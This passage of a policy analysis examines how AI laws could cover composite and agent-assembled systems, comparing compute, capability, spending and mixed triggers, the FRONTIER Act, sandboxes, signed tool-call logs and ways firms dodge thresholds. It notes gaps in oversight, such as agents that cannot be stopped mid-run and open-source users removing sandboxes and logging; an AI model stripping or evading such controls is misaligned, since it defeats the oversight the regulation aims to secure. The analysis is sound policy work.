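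n8n, a German company's platform, shows how little control the supplier may have. Its agent framework is open source, and users arrange the steps of a task on a visual canvas. Staufer and colleagues class it with the business platforms, which typically work with models from several providers. Once a user has set up an n8n agent, an event such as a new email can start it without any human involvement, and they found no documented way to stop one while it runs. Because the code is open, a user with enough skill could also connect models that the company never intended to support.

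The company could test the platform with its default settings and a few strong combinations, but it can't foresee everything that customers will connect. The customer knows what the finished system contains, but may not know how the models inside it behave. A law could divide the work by requiring the company to test what it supplies and business customers to test any system they sell or use in a dangerous field. It would be unreasonable to expect the same of someone who connects a chatbot to a calendar at home.

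### Systems that an agent assembles while it runs

An agent may also assemble a new system in the middle of a task. Suppose someone asks an agent to find out why a company's server is slow. The agent installs a network scanner, calls a second model to read the logs, writes a short program to coordinate them, and deletes the whole setup 20 minutes later. The combination was never released, so a rule that requires a test before release would not apply to it.

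A system that an agent assembles while answering a user's question may have no builder in law. The user modified nothing, and Williams and colleagues exclude people who use a model as it is from their definition of a downstream developer. The agent's supplier built the original agent but not the system it assembled, and the second model's developer may know nothing about that system. A legislature could make the supplier responsible for whatever its agent assembles under the default settings, since the supplier decides what the agent can install and call.

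Evaluators would then test the agent's ability to assemble systems. They could put it on an isolated network with a catalogue of models and tools, ask it to break into the ten practice networks, and let it combine the parts freely. The score would cover everything the agent built, so nobody would have to list the combinations in advance. But the score would be valid only for that catalogue, because a new model or tool could raise it without any change to the agent.

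The supplier could keep the result valid for longer by letting the agent install only what was in the tested catalogue. It could also run the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what its actions can affect. Staufer and colleagues found documentation of sandboxes or similar isolation for nine of the 30 agents. According to Ansari, OpenAI supplies a ready-made sandbox for agents, while the other three companies he studied mostly leave customers to build their own.

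A reliable record of what the agent did would also help. Anthropic and Google already sign some records of their models' tool calls, which makes the records hard to forge. Ansari considers signing the most robust of his 20 methods, although outsiders can't yet verify the records. With such a record, an investigator could work out which parts an agent had combined, even after the agent had deleted them. None of this would stop someone who ran an open-source agent on a private machine, because they could remove the catalogue limit, the sandbox and the logging.

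## Do mixed triggers work better than either kind alone?

A mixed trigger uses more than one measure to decide whom a law covers. In the usual design, an easy-to-apply measure such as training compute selects a small group of models, and only those models undergo expensive capability tests. For single models, this is probably better than either kind of trigger alone, because it avoids most of the testing and still ties the heaviest duties to evidence of danger. It works less well for composite systems, because a system left out by the first measure is never tested for capability.

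### Compute first, capability tests second

Heim and Koessler argue that compute is a crude measure, so passing a compute threshold should trigger only light or reversible duties, such as notifying the regulator, testing the model and temporarily securing its parameters. Test results are a better guide to danger, so they should determine which lasting safeguards the developer needs. If the tests reveal nothing worrying, the developer could drop the temporary precautions.

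Other fields already use a simple threshold to decide what needs a closer assessment. The US Environmental Protection Agency's ecological risk assessments start by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and a fuller study follows only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their risks to society.

Koessler and colleagues add a third kind of threshold, a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Under American aviation rules, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not occur more than once in a billion flight hours. A regulator could use a similar limit to explain why duties should begin when a system breaks into five practice networks rather than four. But estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, so Koessler and colleagues would let these estimates inform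 the capability threshold but not determine it.

The main argument for checking compute first is cost. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion piece, warns that testing every new model for dangerous capabilities would be "a death knell for many startups" and would waste thousands of evaluations on harmless models. It proposes raising the compute threshold whenever a generation of models turns out to be safe.

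Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that compute is a good way to identify the right models. OpenAI's o1-mini, a much smaller version of o1, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, and o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both a few months later. Neither small model is likely to have passed 10^26 operations.

Heim and Koessler expect that scaffolds, fine-tuning and similar improvements won't let a model skip several generations, partly because some of them work better on larger models. To allow for future improvements, they suggest regulators could set the compute threshold about ten times lower. Their argument gives some reason to think the largest models will stay ahead, but it is less reassuring about composite systems, which can be dangerous without being the most capable in the world.

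This design therefore helps mainly in case C, where a covered developer builds the system, and partly in case A, where an outside builder uses a model above the threshold. It does not help in case B, where every component is below the threshold.

### What a good filter is worth

An invented example shows how much depends on the first measure. Suppose outside builders have assembled 1,000 composite systems entirely from models below the compute threshold, and ten of them are dangerous. A capability test costs $100,000, correctly flags 80% of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The table compares several ways to choose which systems to test. The results are averages, so some are fractions.

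| Systems tested | Cost of tests | Dangerous systems flagged | Harmless systems flagged | Dangerous systems missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | $100 million | 8.0 | 49.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 chosen by a good filter, including nine dangerous ones | $10 million | 7.2 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| 100 chosen by a weak filter, including four dangerous ones | $10 million | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| 100 chosen at random | $10 million | 0.8 | 5.0 | 9.2 |
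| Those with a model above the compute threshold | $0 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |

The good filter cuts the cost by 90% and loses less than one dangerous system on average. With it, about 61% of the systems evaluators flag are dangerous, compared with about 14% when they test everything. Far fewer firms with harmless systems would therefore have to argue that legal duties shouldn't apply to them.

Testing the other 900 systems would cost $90 million and find an average of 0.8 more dangerous ones, or about $113 million for each. That might still be worth paying, because under the frontier laws $1 billion of property damage counts as a catastrophe. The tests would cover their cost if each dangerous system had more than about an 11% chance of causing that much damage and a flag would prevent it. With the weak filter, the remaining systems include six dangerous ones, and finding each would cost about $19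 million.

All 1,000 systems are in case B, which a compute filter excludes by design, so the filter selects none of them and requires the least testing of any in the table. Improving the capability test from 80% to 100% accuracy would make no difference, because evaluators would never run the test.

Lowering the compute threshold would help somewhat. If 400 of the systems, including five of the dangerous ones, contained a model above the new threshold, and the law required tests of whole systems, evaluators would spend $40 million to find four dangerous systems. They would also flag about 20 harmless ones. This approach would cost four times as much as the good filter and provide little more than half the benefit.

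A better filter might ask builders what their product is meant to do, whether it can run code on other people's computers and how many attempts it makes. If the form cost $500 to complete, covering all 1,000 systems would cost $500,000. But a builder could describe a hacking tool as network-monitoring software. If three of the nine builders the filter should catch did this, the tests would find only 4.8 dangerous systems on average. The filter's accuracy is the most important number in the example and the hardest to know in advance.

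Coverage also depends on how a law combines its measures. If it covers only systems that use a model above the compute threshold *and* pass the good filter, it covers none of the 1,000. If it covers systems that meet *either* condition, it covers all nine dangerous systems that the good filter finds. A compute threshold therefore does no harm in case B as long as the law can cover systems that don't meet it.

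### Compute spent on running a system

Composite systems often gain ability by using more compute after training, so a law could count the compute used to run them, which Transformer suggests as one way to update compute thresholds. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a claim by the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown that letting a model reason for longer was like a 100,000-fold improvement in efficiency. Even if the real figure is much smaller, a measure that ignores this compute leaves out an important source of ability.

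Running a model takes roughly 2 × P × T operations, where P is the number of parameters it uses for each token and T is the number of tokens. Suppose the ten-person firm's flaw finder uses a model with 37 billion active parameters and spends 100 million tokens on each attempt. Its total for 20 attempts on each of ten networks would be:

2 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (10^8) × 200 ≈ 1.5 × 10^21 operations

A travel chatbot that used the same model and had 10 million customers, each using 100,000 tokens a month, would need about 7.4 × 10^22 operations a month. That is 50 times as much as the flaw finder's whole attack. A threshold for total running compute would therefore mostly catch popular products.

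Counting compute per task would work better. The flaw finder uses 100 million tokens on one attempt, while the chatbot might use a few thousand on one answer. A threshold of 10 million tokens per task would separate them, but it would also cover harmless systems that write long programs or search large archives. Builders could avoid it by dividing one task into many small ones, so the law would have to define a task. Regulators also couldn't check the count for an open-weight model on a private machine.

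Running compute also depends on settings that the builder or customer can change. It is therefore more useful as one question on the builder's form than as the only filter, especially if the law counts the highest setting the product allows.

The boundary between training a model and running it may also disappear. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask what should happen if a model keeps learning while people use it. If all the computation from that use counted as training, a popular model could pass 10^26 operations because it had many users.

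### A power to cover systems below the threshold

The EU AI Act combines a compute threshold with a power to designate models below it as having systemic risk. Heim and Koessler broadly approve of this approach, including the developer's right to argue that a model above the threshold is harmless. But they note that the Act doesn't define what it means for a less capable model to have an "equivalent" impact.

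How well a designation power works depends on how good the regulator's information is. Suppose a regulator could test 20 of the 1,000 systems a year. If it chose them at random, it would find a dangerous one about once every six years. If tips from researchers, customers and victims were good enough that one in four of the systems it tested was dangerous, it would find four a year, at a cost of $2 million. Adding this to a compute trigger would be cheap, but the regulator would still miss many dangerous systems, and some tips would come only after an attack.

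The EU's power applies only to models, so it is most useful in case C, where a covered developer assembles a product from its own smaller models. To reach the ten-person firm, a legislature would have to let the regulator designate finished systems and their builders.

Ball and Ramakrishnan are wary of capability triggers, but they say it might be reasonable to impose duties on any developer whose "model or system" clearly shows certain highly dangerous capabilities, if legislators write the rule cautiously. Such a narrow rule could cover a composite system without requiring every builder to run tests.

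### Triggers based on the developer's size

Ball and Ramakrishnan would mainly use the developer's spending as the trigger. Their $1 billion rule applies to spending in the previous calendar year and planned spending in the current one. They argue that companies change more slowly than models, so legislators would have to update the rule less often. A high threshold also spares start-ups and leaves the regulator with only a few companies to watch.

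They compare AI companies with banks. A drug stays much the same after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Composite systems are more like the bank's product, because a builder can replace a model or add a tool at any time.

The approach works best in case C. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer with two models, a skilled agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it. The two could be dangerous together even if each might look acceptable alone. A rule that covers the whole company could require it to assess the combination. The rule might also require the company to report any major decision likely to increase capability, including putting an existing model into a new system, so nobody would need to decide whether the result was legally a new model.

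Case A is harder because the spending rule covers the large model's developer but not a small outside builder. The rule could even miss a software company that spent $2 billion a year on scaffolds for other companies' models, because the sample text counts only work intended to develop or train models. The ten-person firm in case B spends far less than any plausible threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this weakness. They would still want special rules for the largest companies if models well behind the frontier became dangerous, but they say they have no very good answer for everyone else. They suggest a separate rule for firms behind the frontier if only a manageable number build dangerous systems, along with heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

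A mixed trigger could be a single model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or it could require both such a model and a certain level of spending. The second version is narrower and resembles the FRONTIER Act.

### How the FRONTIER Act combines its conditions

The conditions in the FRONTIER Act are cumulative. Under the July text from the US House of Representatives, a company has duties as a frontier developer only if it has trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. It must write a framework for assessing dangerous capabilities only if it also meets the revenue and spending conditions for a "large" developer, including at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years.

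The spending condition leaves out some models that exceed the compute threshold. At the optimistic hardware prices Heim and Koessler assumed, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, or 7% of the $1 billion threshold. A company could train a frontier model, publish the required report and still have no duty to test the model for dangerous capabilities.

Even for large developers, test results don't decide whether the law applies. Each developer sets its own risk thresholds, checks its frontier models against them and uses the results when deciding whether to release a model or use it internally. The government would set minimum requirements for the frameworks that contain these thresholds, which could make the thresholds stricter.

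The bill also repeats the state laws' exclusion for harm from a frontier model "in combination with other software" when the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. This is fair to developers, who shouldn't have to answer for every product that includes their model, but it weakens coverage in case A. If the ten-person firm used a frontier model only to write reports for customers, while smaller models found and exploited the flaws, the frontier model's developer could argue that its model didn't materially contribute. That argument would be much weaker if the frontier model chose which flaws to attack. The bill doesn't define a material contribution, so courts or regulators would have to decide the cases in between.

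The emergency powers reach further than the other provisions. Unless it says otherwise, an order also applies to models made by changing the named model's parameters, including by merging it with another model. It extends to later models trained in substantial part on the named model's outputs, so it could cover a small distilled model far below 10^26. But a scaffold changes no parameters. The Secretary of Commerce would also need to find an imminent catastrophic risk from a frontier model before issuing a final order. It is unclear whether an order would bind an unrelated company that had trained the smaller model, because an order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and others who knowingly act with them.

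The table shows who would have duties under each design. The design in the fourth row uses the builder's form described above, followed by a test of the finished product.

| Design | Case A: outside builder, large model | Case B: only smaller models | Case C: covered developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, then capability tests | The model's developer | Nobody | The developer, for its large models |
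| Compute, plus designation of smaller models | The model's developer | A component's developer, if the regulator designates the component | The developer, including for any smaller models the regulator designates |
| Developer's spending | The model's developer, if it spends enough | Usually nobody | The developer, for all its AI work |
| Purpose and tools, then a test of the system | The builder, if the system crosses the capability threshold | The builder, if the system crosses the capability threshold | The developer, for each system that crosses it |
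| FRONTIER Act | The model's developer, with more duties if it is large | Nobody | The developer, for its frontier models |

### How many models will the threshold cover?

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure would be 61 if investment levels off, or 528 if AI becomes very profitable and more companies train large models. The forecast leaves out secret models and counts later versions built on the same original training run as one model, so a law that counted each version separately would cover more. For the EU's lower threshold of 10^25, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028.

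These forecasts create pressure to raise the threshold. The FRONTIER Act would let the new Under Secretary for AI Security raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review them at least every two years, try to cover only the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, and consider improvements in algorithms, which can make smaller models more dangerous. Yet if the Under Secretary found that models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations had become dangerous, he or she could only ask Congress to change the law.

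Heim and Koessler see reasons both to raise and to lower a threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but they can also justify raising it, because more small companies and universities will be able to train models that exceed it. Better evidence that large models are safe, or better defences against attacks, would also justify a higher threshold. A power only to raise the threshold is based on the assumption that the reasons for raising it will always outweigh the reasons for lowering it.

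Raising the threshold also creates more case B systems. If it rose from 10^26 to 10^27, the models in between would fall below it, and products built on them would move from case A to case B without becoming any less capable. Keeping the threshold fixed has the opposite effect, since builders who want the best components will increasingly choose models above it.

Heim and Koessler mention an alternative threshold that would automatically stay at a tenth of the largest training run so far. In Epoch AI's central forecast, only 11 notable models released in 2030 would be above such a threshold, so regulators would have a manageable workload. But the same forecast assumes that the largest run grows 4.6-fold each year, so the world's largest model would fall below the threshold after about 18 months. By then it might be cheap and widely available, and builders could put it into systems that the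 law no longer covered.

### What firms would choose to build

Every threshold gives firms a reason to stay on the unregulated side. With a compute threshold, a developer could stop at 9 × 10^25 operations and lose little capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the developer might also exploit disputes about what to count, such as failed training runs it has to restart. The developer could then build a product from two smaller models instead of training one large one. A law meant to reduce danger might therefore encourage composite systems that are harder to regulate.

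The strength of this incentive depends on how much it costs to comply above the threshold. A developer planning a $70 million training run probably wouldn't redesign it to avoid $200,000 of tests and paperwork, but it might do so to avoid $20 million. This is another reason to attach only light duties to the compute threshold and save the expensive ones for systems that tests show to be dangerous.

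Spending thresholds encourage companies to split their work among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect courts and regulators to handle this, because few companies can spend this much and banking and labour law already have tests for common control. The FRONTIER Act combines the revenue and spending of affiliates. However, the July US House text defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary", so a literal reading might leave out a subsidiary the developer owns directly.

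The bill's definition of AI development spending also includes security and evaluation. A frontier developer that had spent $980 million over three years could reach the $1 billion threshold by spending another $20 million on safety tests. Few companies will be that close to the threshold, but legislators could fix this by leaving safety spending out of the total.

Firms would try to stay below a capability threshold too, and sometimes this would benefit the public. If the ten-person firm removed the flaw finder's ability to attack live networks so that it scored below five, the product would be less dangerous. But if the firm sold the attack tool separately and told customers how to connect it, the score would fall while the danger remained. The test would therefore need to include any add-ons that the builder sells or recommends.
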